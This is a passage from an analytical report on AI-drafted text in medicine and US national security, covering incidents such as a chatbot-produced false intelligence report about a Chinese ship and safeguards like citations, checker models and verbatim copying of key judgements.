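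Studies of everyday use suggest that clinicians are more critical than Biro and colleagues' experiment implies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the replies that AI drafted for them, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing. The drafts were generally longer than the clinicians' own replies, so clinicians probably made some of the edits to shorten them. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used AI to write their notes. About 41 percent said they corrected nearly all of the notes, and 16 percent said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Such surveys cannot count the errors that doctors overlook.

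*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, also looked for signs of copying. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but much weaker evidence about rare errors, since a false detail copied into one note in fifty would hardly change the overall pattern.

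People and software can also do better together than people alone. When Bedi and colleagues gave clinicians a program that highlighted possible omissions, the share of omissions they found themselves rose from 50.4 to 60.3 percent. Including the omissions that the program brought to their attention raised coverage to 79.0 percent, and the reviews took no longer. The program directed the clinicians to particular sentences in the source, whereas the physicians in Biro's study received a finished reply and had to find any problems themselves.

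## Incidents and everyday use in government

Government offices already use language models widely, according to the public evidence, which consists of announcements, press reports and a few official inquiries. According to one press account, this use also led the US military to prepare an armed operation on the basis of a false report. Nobody knows how many errors are in the text that government offices produce every day, unlike in experiments where researchers plant the errors themselves.

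### From travel forms to reports for Congress

The largest known deployment is GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal for commercial language models. The department announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Google's Gemini was the first model available, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026. Staff can now ask a second supplier's model to check a draft, although the research on shared errors suggests the second model will miss some of the same errors as the first.

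The portal had 1.5 million users by June 2026, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). That is up to half of the people it is meant for, but a "user" could be anyone from a person who drafts on it all day to one who tried it once. Documents written for legislators, such as reports to Congress, can bear on a decision to go to war, as the Iraq estimate did in 2002.

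Much of the work is more routine. ChatGPT on the portal is meant for document-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. All three models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. An analyst should therefore not paste the intercepted call about the launchers into GenAI.mil, but could use the portal to summarize foreign news reports about the same garrison. That summary might later go into a classified assessment.

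Intelligence agencies have their own tools, such as the CIA's Osiris and the AI "coworkers" meant to help draft key judgements. The strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released in January 2026 aims to give all 3 million staff access to leading models "at all classification levels", according to a memo quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. The government also has no single set of standards for verifying what the tools produce (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). A principal who receives briefings from two offices can't assume that both offices checked them the same way.

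### A president and a chatbot

According to press reports, President Trump "spent hours" talking to the chatbot Grok in December 2025 during an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk, whose company developed it. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces captured Maduro the following month. Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the press reports in a letter sent on 29 October 2026. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the letter.

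The timing does not show that Grok influenced the decision. Trump presumably also had military and intelligence advice, and no transcript of the conversation is public. But if the reports are right, Trump did much the same as The Cipher Brief's hypothetical commander. An intelligence analyst answering his question would have had to follow ODNI's analytic standards, which do not apply to Grok, and no analyst is known to have checked Grok's answer.

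Raskin and Garcia argue that the questions and answers are presidential records, which the White House must preserve by law. If it has preserved them, investigators could one day compare what the chatbot wrote with what the president decided, which is rarely possible with spoken advice. The two representatives asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on how the White House keeps such records, among other matters. The National Archives says federal agency staff should keep AI output they rely on to make decisions, but Wilkinson points out that each agency decides when a use is important enough to count.

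### The Chinese ship

The most serious reported incident became public on 18 September 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

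An analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with AI. The analyst entered information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated the report.

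The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. The military then called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

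In this account, the error came from the chatbot's analysis, and the formatting made the analysis look like the reports officers are used to trusting. Nobody has said whether the formatting also changed the wording, and the text is not public. If the chatbot had written that the cargo "may include" nuclear components, the formatting step could have removed the "may".

For the same reason, it is unclear whether the error was strictly a hallucination. The chatbot may have invented the components, or it may have found a real item with both civilian and nuclear uses and given it the alarming interpretation. A reviewer could catch an invention by comparing the report with the manifest, but would need to know the equipment to recognise a bad interpretation.

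CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The use of classified intercepts from government databases suggests a government system, but the distinction may not have made much difference. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026).

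The whole account comes from unnamed sources, and some details have more support than others. The counts below come from Israel National News and from the CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

| Detail | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
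| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | One |

The many outlets that repeated the story all relied on CNN, so their reports do not make it better supported. At least one, The Jerusalem Post, also changed the story. It wrote that a special operations analyst discovered the use of AI, but in CNN's text the analyst wrote the report and other officials discovered the problem. The Post also attributed the detail about the aircraft to "the two other sources", which makes it seem that all four sources described either the boarding party or the aircraft, while in CNN's text only three did.

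Officials have neither confirmed nor denied the incident. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer the news agency AFP. A Defense Department official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning".

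Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for an investigation on 21 September, according to the date Targeted News Service gives for Reed's news release. They asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give the departments' inspectors general unrestricted access. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they also wanted to know whether other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed.

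The material the senators released contains no independent evidence. Their letter says that the Pacific command distributed the report, but the press accounts name that command only as the source of the underlying information. An investigation could establish who released the report and whether anyone reviewed it first.

Most of the known follow-up has been further requests. Raskin and Garcia cited the ship in their October letter. All five legislators belonged to the minority party in their chambers, so they could not compel answers on their own. As of early December 2026, no inspector general appears to have published findings on the incident.

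### A late check

The incident looks like a failure of review at several steps. The analyst accepted the chatbot's identification of the cargo. If a reviewer approved the report before it circulated, they missed the error too. Officers then planned a boarding and sent up aircraft before anyone established what the identification was based on. Asking for the evidence, as Gates did with the president's briefers, might have exposed the error much earlier.

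However, officials re-examined the intelligence in 2026, as they should before a dangerous operation. They discovered the error from the paperwork and stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship. People have also made similar mistakes without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship spent weeks in a stand-off at sea before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none.

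Both interpretations fit the reported facts, but how often such a late check would work matters more. If officials caught only a third of errors, as physicians did with errors planted in drafted messages, two mistaken boardings would go ahead for every one stopped. Officers about to board a Chinese ship are probably much more careful than physicians answering routine messages, but no one has measured how often they catch such errors.

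CNN's sources described when officials rechecked the intelligence but not what prompted them to. If a standing rule required them to trace it to its source before a boarding, they would probably do the same next time, but if one officer happened to find the claim odd, a different officer might have let it pass.

A ship also moves slowly, so staff can usually follow it for hours or days and delay a boarding while someone rereads the manifest. A leader who has minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons on warning cannot count on a similar delay.

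The incident gives some support to Shanahan's concern about AI used outside nuclear command systems. Armed forces moved towards a confrontation with a nuclear power because of a report written with AI, and its recipients apparently did not know how the analyst had produced it. But the forces were conventional, and no source has said that the report reached the president or affected the alert level of nuclear forces.

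### The match that was never played

A British case is less dangerous but much better documented. In November 2025 the football club Aston Villa hosted Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting supporters. A local safety advisory group, which includes the council, emergency services and others, had barred them after West Midlands Police warned of disorder. The police intelligence material mentioned a nonexistent earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, another English club.

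The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of Parliament that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, saying that an officer had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, which had produced the match. He had only just learned where the claim came from, almost three months after the ban. In a military crisis, a commander who asked where a claim came from might have to decide long before getting the right answer.

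Anyone with an internet connection could have checked the match in a minute or two. The failure is a bad sign for claims that are much harder to check, such as what a ship is carrying, or that require an expert or access to classified files.

The home secretary asked Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the force's evidence. His inspectorate found that the invented match was one of several inaccuracies. The force had also made exaggerated or untrue claims about the disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024, including the number of officers the Dutch police had deployed. Cooke attributed much of the problem to confirmation bias, because the force had looked for evidence to support the ban it already favoured. Guildford retired soon after the findings came out.

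If an officer had deleted the invented match, the other exaggerations would have remained and the group might well have reached the same decision, so it would be wrong to say that Copilot caused the ban. The case resembles the Iraq estimate, in which analysts' shared expectations did more damage than any single sentence. It also suggests how a model's inventions get past reviewers, since people are less likely to check a claim that supports what they already believe.

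The inspectorate also found that the police had overstated the threat from the Israeli fans and understated the threat to them. These misstatements may have misled the advisory group more than the invented match, which attracted much of the public attention. For example, if fans are likely to be attacked, protecting them is an alternative to a ban. A reader who checked every claim in the police material would have found the invented match but might not have noticed that the danger to the fans was missing.

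### Citations to studies that do not exist

In May 2025 a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health with more than 500 citations. Journalists at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written the paper listed under her name. *The Washington Post* found that some of the references contained traces of a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and issued a corrected version, but did not confirm that anyone had used AI.

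Citations help reviewers only if someone checks them. Unchecked citations may give readers unearned confidence that the claims have support. Outsiders could check the facts in the commission's report and the police material, but a classified intelligence report about a ship has no readers outside the government, so the staff who handle it have to find any errors themselves.

### The school in Minab

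The senators' letter and the House letter both mention the ship alongside a US strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The strike, in late February 2026, killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Raskin and Garcia put the number at 123. The letters describe both cases as failures of AI, but the reported causes were different.

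The building had once been part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The Decoder takes these findings from a *Los Angeles Times* report on the investigation. It also cites *The New York Times*, which reported that the images of the site were seven years old.

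The military used AI heavily in the campaign. Anthropic's Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But the two central failures that investigators reportedly identified were a missed note and systems that did not exchange data, not something a model wrote. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

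The analyst's warning was never in the documents that commanders could see, so Minab is not an example of a misleading summary. Even a model that summarised the official entry faithfully would have repeated that the building was a naval facility. The disaster reports in Kumar's study had a similar problem.

AI might even have helped. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare target entries with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. A model with access to both databases might also have found the 2019 note. But choosing 1,000 targets in a day leaves much less time to examine each one. US procedure includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether commanders used it before the strike. Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon programme that Maven grew out of, said there was no excuse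 for failing to verify the intelligence.

### What incidents leave out

Like the historical cases, these incidents do not show how often errors occur. A faulty report becomes a public incident only if someone acts on it, someone discovers the fault, and someone tells the press or an inquiry, so two agencies with one public incident each could have very different error rates.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
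|---|---|---|
| Reports written with AI | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports with a serious error | 1,000 | 10 |
| Faulty reports that lead to an operation | 10 | 2 |
| Of these, errors that staff discover | 5 | 2 |
| Incidents that become public | 1 | 1 |

Agency A makes serious errors a hundred times as often as Agency B, but a newspaper reader would see no difference. The source who told CNN that such errors were not isolated gave a reason to doubt that the ship was the only case, but did not say how often they happened.

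Whether anyone discovers an error also depends on what kind it is. The misidentified cargo, the imaginary match and the nonexistent studies were all claims that someone could check and find false. If a summary leaves out a warning, there may be no operation to stop and no strange claim to investigate. If a model changes "may be fuelling" to "are fuelling" and the crews really are fuelling, nobody has a reason to look at the wording. Nearly all the public cases are therefore inventions, although omissions were much more common than inventions in GPT-4's clinical notes. A government that designed its safeguards around known incidents would probably pay too little attention to missing caveats.

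Successes rarely become public either. Admiral Frank Bradley leads Special Operations Command, whose analyst reportedly wrote the false report about the ship. He said in August 2026 that faster intelligence work with AI lets his forces carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago (Defense One, 2026). Bradley has an interest in defending the tools his staff use, but his claim is plausible, and secrecy makes most such missions hard to count. If AI has helped identify a hundred suspicious cargoes correctly, the one mistake should be weighed against those successes and against the mistakes analysts would have made without AI.

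The senators asked about other significant failures. A complete answer would give the number of known errors, but not how many reports staff wrote with AI or how many of those were right.

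## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested several ways to make generated text easier to check, mostly on volunteers reading web answers or short articles. They have hardly tested rules that bar a model from working on certain sentences, although such rules address the loss of caveats more directly.

### Links from each sentence to its source

A link after each sentence lets the reviewer check it against the page that is supposed to support it. These links help reviewers catch invented claims but not omitted caveats, because a caveat missing from the draft has no link to follow.

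A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. A judging model then compared each claim with the cited page. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims.

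Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that briefings that condense hundreds of reports could also contain many unsupported claims.

The test was strict because a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which 78 to 94 percent of citations were accurate, and another on which the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. An agency would have to measure citation accuracy on its own reports.

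People also trust a text more when it has links, whether or not they open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the researchers had swapped in random citations from other people's questions. They checked the citations on fewer than 10 percent of the answers that had any. In another user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time on every platform. In a study of 4,927 Americans, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), broken or invented links raised trust about as much as valid ones.

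A principal may trust a page more because it is full of links, even if nobody has opened them. It would be safer to give the links to the reviewer and tell the principal which claims a person has checked.

Unlike most of these volunteers, reviewers have a duty to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to a reviewer's. They asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three short articles, after making about 30 percent of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the rest had an explanation written by an AI.

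| | Full article | Matching paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers detected | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The last row is calculated from the two rows above it, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. People with the AI explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers, but overall accuracy barely differed because they accepted nearly all the right ones. At these speeds, checking a draft with forty claims would take about 31 minutes with the full text, 22 with matching paragraphs and 17 with explanations.

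The test probably understates how well AI explanations could work, because Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer but had instructed the model to justify the answer. People did somewhat better with the full text than with matching paragraphs when an answer drew on several parts of an article, although the difference was not statistically significant. A search for paragraphs containing words like "crews", "fuelling" and "missiles" could also miss one elsewhere that describes the driver as unreliable.

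### A second model as checker

A second model can compare the draft with the reports before a person sees it, and can also work through a checklist. For the sentence "Crews at the northern garrison are fuelling missiles", the checklist might include whether the report used "may have", who the source was, how many missiles the report covered, and which night.

Checklists help models judge a little more accurately whether a text is faithful to its source. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a model score texts on a list of questions about matters such as accuracy and attribution, then trained a small program to turn the scores into a verdict. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful texts that pass and the share of unfaithful ones that fail. With a plain instruction, balanced accuracy was 76.7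 percent on answers written from retrieved documents and 70.1 percent on news summaries. The checklist raised these figures to 81.6 and 74.9 percent. Having several models debate the verdict produced worse results than the plain instruction.

The texts were in languages other than English, so the results are relevant to agencies that read foreign sources. The checklist's accuracy on news summaries ranged from 64.7 percent in Amharic to 85.5 percent in Spanish. Sheth and colleagues measured overall faithfulness rather than lost hedges. A checklist for finding omissions needs its own test, since the models in Fox and colleagues' study failed to flag most notes with omissions even after listing the facts in the source.

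Suppose a checker correctly classifies 80 percent of sound claims and 80 percent of faulty ones, and a draft has forty claims with a 3 percent error rate. On average, the draft contains 1.2 errors. The checker flags about one of them, along with about eight sound claims. At 33 seconds per claim, the reviewer can look up all nine in about five minutes, instead of taking 22 minutes to check the whole draft. However, the checker marks one in five errors as sound, and these stay in the draft if the reviewer looks up only the flagged claims.

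Some false alarms come from accurate background that isn't in the source. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human-written science summaries scored below those of all five models when the checkers could use only the source paper, but their scores recovered when the checkers could also search the web. A checker limited to the source would similarly flag an analyst's addition, from memory, that a garrison held an exercise last year. That flag is useful in intelligence work because analysts should say where their information comes from.

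The checker may also share the drafter's errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another company found 56.7 percent. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker outside model did no better than Claude. Song could not fully verify the records of Claude's reviews, so the comparison is tentative.

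Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judging models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that the most accurate models shared even more of their errors. They recommend using a small set of examples with known answers to find the shared mistakes. An intelligence agency could build such a set from old reports in which analysts have marked every caveat.

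Automatic checking can also create unwarranted trust. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an AI explanation rated their trust in the AI behind the original answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article, although the answers were equally accurate. Marking a briefing "checked by AI" might similarly raise a principal's trust in it.

### Marking doubtful passages

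*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that citations in ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM give reviewers access to the source but don't show which sentences are most likely to be wrong. It describes a tool that marks the doubtful sentences. Marking saves time, and it can also help reviewers find omissions. Clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study found more omissions, without taking longer, when software highlighted possible gaps.

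Marks can also make people distrust accurate text. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. Li and Aral found that colours showing a model's confidence lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low. A reviewer with five minutes left might delete a marked sentence even if it is an accurate warning.

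Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, with various labels for confidence or sources. The labels had a small effect on how accurate the answers seemed, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. That is not very reassuring for crisis decisions, because a principal has to act before learning whether the answer is right.

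People also interpret confidence labels differently. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had double-checked. A principal who sees "75% confidence" beside the fuelling sentence might read it as the probability of an attack. A label that gives a reason, such as "second-hand source" or "the report has 'may have'", should be harder to misread, though it still needs testing.

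### Copying key judgements word for word

The surest way to preserve a hedge is to stop the model from rewriting it. Ordinary software can copy each key judgement from the approved assessment, with its confidence level and any dissent, and lock that text, leaving the model to write only the background. The model shouldn't do the copying, because AI assistants sometimes altered quotations in the European broadcasters' test. A program can compare the copied text with the original in less than a second.

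No public experiment seems to have tested this method on briefings, so the case for it rests on what is known about how caveats get lost. The method would have kept "we judge" in the 2002 white paper on Iraq, but it would not have restored the caveats already missing from the key judgements of the secret estimate. It also cannot make two readers agree on what "probably" means.

The main drawback of copying judgements is the space they take. Ten judgements of 60 words each, with confidence levels and dissents, come to 600 words, which is more than a page and takes two or three minutes to read. Staff will want to select a few, so important ones may still be left out. The copied sentences may also make the generated text around them seem more authoritative, so the layout should show clearly where they end.

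### A second draft, or one written by a person

A reviewer who compares two drafts based on the same reports can find an omission that no link would reveal. If one draft mentions the driver and the other doesn't, the reviewer sees the difference without reading forty pages.

The benefit depends on whether the drafts' errors are independent. Suppose each of two models leaves out the driver 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both leave him out in 9 percent of cases. If the errors are as correlated as those of the nine judges, with a coefficient of 0.39, both leave him out in about 17 percent. The chance that exactly one draft mentions him, so that the reviewer sees a difference, falls from 42 percent to about 26 percent.

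The closest evidence is Song's experiment on reviewing. Of the errors found by at least one of two reviews, both reviews found 41 percent when different models wrote them and 52 percent when the same model wrote both. Different models therefore complemented each other only slightly more than one model complemented itself. Writing a summary is also a different task from looking for errors.

Comparing drafts takes time, and most differences will be harmless changes of wording. Agreement between drafts doesn't confirm that they are accurate, because both come from the same reports.

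One safeguard is to require a person to write the briefing without AI, since that person would probably make different mistakes from a model. The rule also keeps some analysts familiar enough with the raw reports to question a generated draft. Staff need hours to write a full briefing, so in a fast crisis the rule might cover only the key judgements and confidence levels. It would have to bar drafting suggestions as well, because writers in earlier experiments shifted their opinions even when they rejected what the model proposed. The rule also helps less if the writer has been reading generated summaries all day.

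People lose caveats too, as the Gulf of Tonkin and Iraq cases show, so an unaided draft is not automatically the safer one.

### Disclosure, sourcing and records

Shanahan regards disclosure as the minimum safeguard. He wants national security leaders to require an explicit statement whenever staff have used generative AI in an assessment that supports the development of nuclear options. Without such a statement, which takes seconds to add, a principal may not know that a model was involved.

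But a label does not make the text more accurate. Li and Aral found that people trusted identical search results less when told that AI had generated them. A label would probably make a principal more cautious about the true sentences as well as the false ones. If staff use models for nearly everything, every briefing will carry the label and readers will stop noticing it. A more useful label would identify the generated passages and name the person who checked them against the sources.

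Following ODNI's sourcing standards does not guarantee accuracy either. The false report about the Chinese ship followed the standard format, so a reviewer has to confirm that the draft describes its source and also open the source itself.

Records rules can help investigators afterward, but not the principal who is reading the briefing. According to Wilkinson, the National Archives' guidance covers AI output that staff rely on in decisions or put into an agency system. If an office saved the reports, the model's version, instructions and draft, and every edit, investigators could count how often hedges disappeared and see who removed them. They could also draw on these files for the known-answer examples that Hossain and colleagues recommend. Software can save all these records automatically.

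### US rules after the 2024 memorandum

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied the president's National Security Memorandum 25 on AI, banned agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers that it was. The word "solely" left a large gap in this disclosure rule, since an analyst who had rewritten one paragraph could argue that the warning was unnecessary. The framework also required realistic testing and measures against automation bias for high-impact uses, including the use of AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence.

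President Trump revoked the memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires agencies to test their AI systems, train staff in the systems' limitations and hold commanders accountable for lawful use. Its public text mentions neither nuclear weapons nor warnings on AI-written analysis. NSPM-11 also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so similar rules may exist out of public view.

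Experts interpret the change very differently. The privacy group EPIC describes the memorandum as removing guardrails on AI (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more careful stance than the administration took in 2025. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assess the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it treats both speed and safeguards as requirements. Horowitz sees more continuity than change but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry it out.

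### The argument over speed and standards

The Pentagon argues that staff need the best models now, on the networks where they work. In May 2026 it announced agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to put their technology on classified networks. Its stated aims, quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), are to "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making". In his memorandum, Trump adds that "undue bureaucracy" had slowed adoption while competitors deployed their own systems, and he directs agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

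The argument against delay is serious. If analysts can read only a quarter of the incoming reports, each month of delay leaves warnings unread and uninvestigated.

Senators Warner, Reed and Coons accept that AI has a place in analysis. In the letter that IANS quotes, they argue that strong professional standards should keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence product that agencies circulate, especially any that could prompt military action against a nuclear-armed adversary. They criticise the revocation of the 2024 memorandum and a Pentagon strategy that, in their view, treats governance as an obstacle. They also warn that errors could make the American public and allies trust US intelligence less.

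No office can guarantee error-free work, with or without AI. A maximum error rate on test drafts would be easier to enforce. But the senators' demand is compatible with much of what the Pentagon wants. The department could give every analyst a leading model and still require a named person to trace the central claim to its source, such as a ship's cargo manifest, before forces move.

The conflict is harder to avoid when there are many targets. Checking 1,000 targets for five minutes each takes about 83 hours of staff time, or ten people working a full shift. A commander who wants to strike that many targets in a day has to find the ten people, strike fewer targets or skip the check.

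### What a promise of human control covers

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement does not cover what a president reads before deciding, so a president could keep to it and still order a launch because a summary had changed "may have started fuelling" to "are fuelling".

Some commitments to human control over nuclear weapons also cover steps before the final order. Shanahan writes that France, Britain and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. A draft of the US declaration on military AI contained similar words, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The 2024 framework also covered "informing", until Trump revoked it. US law is narrower. The defence act for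 2025, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, protects the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions.

"Informing" plausibly includes briefings, but even this wording requires only that people take part. In the fuelling example, an analyst asks for the summary, a reviewer approves it, a briefer presents it and the president decides, which meets that requirement even though the hedge has been lost.

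The Federation of American Scientists' memo also argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. It proposes testing AI systems with the people who will use them, under realistic conditions that include fatigue, distraction and pressure. For briefings, an agency could give reviewers drafts known to omit caveats at the end of a night shift. It could then bar the tool from crisis work until reviewers catch a set share of the omissions before the deadline.
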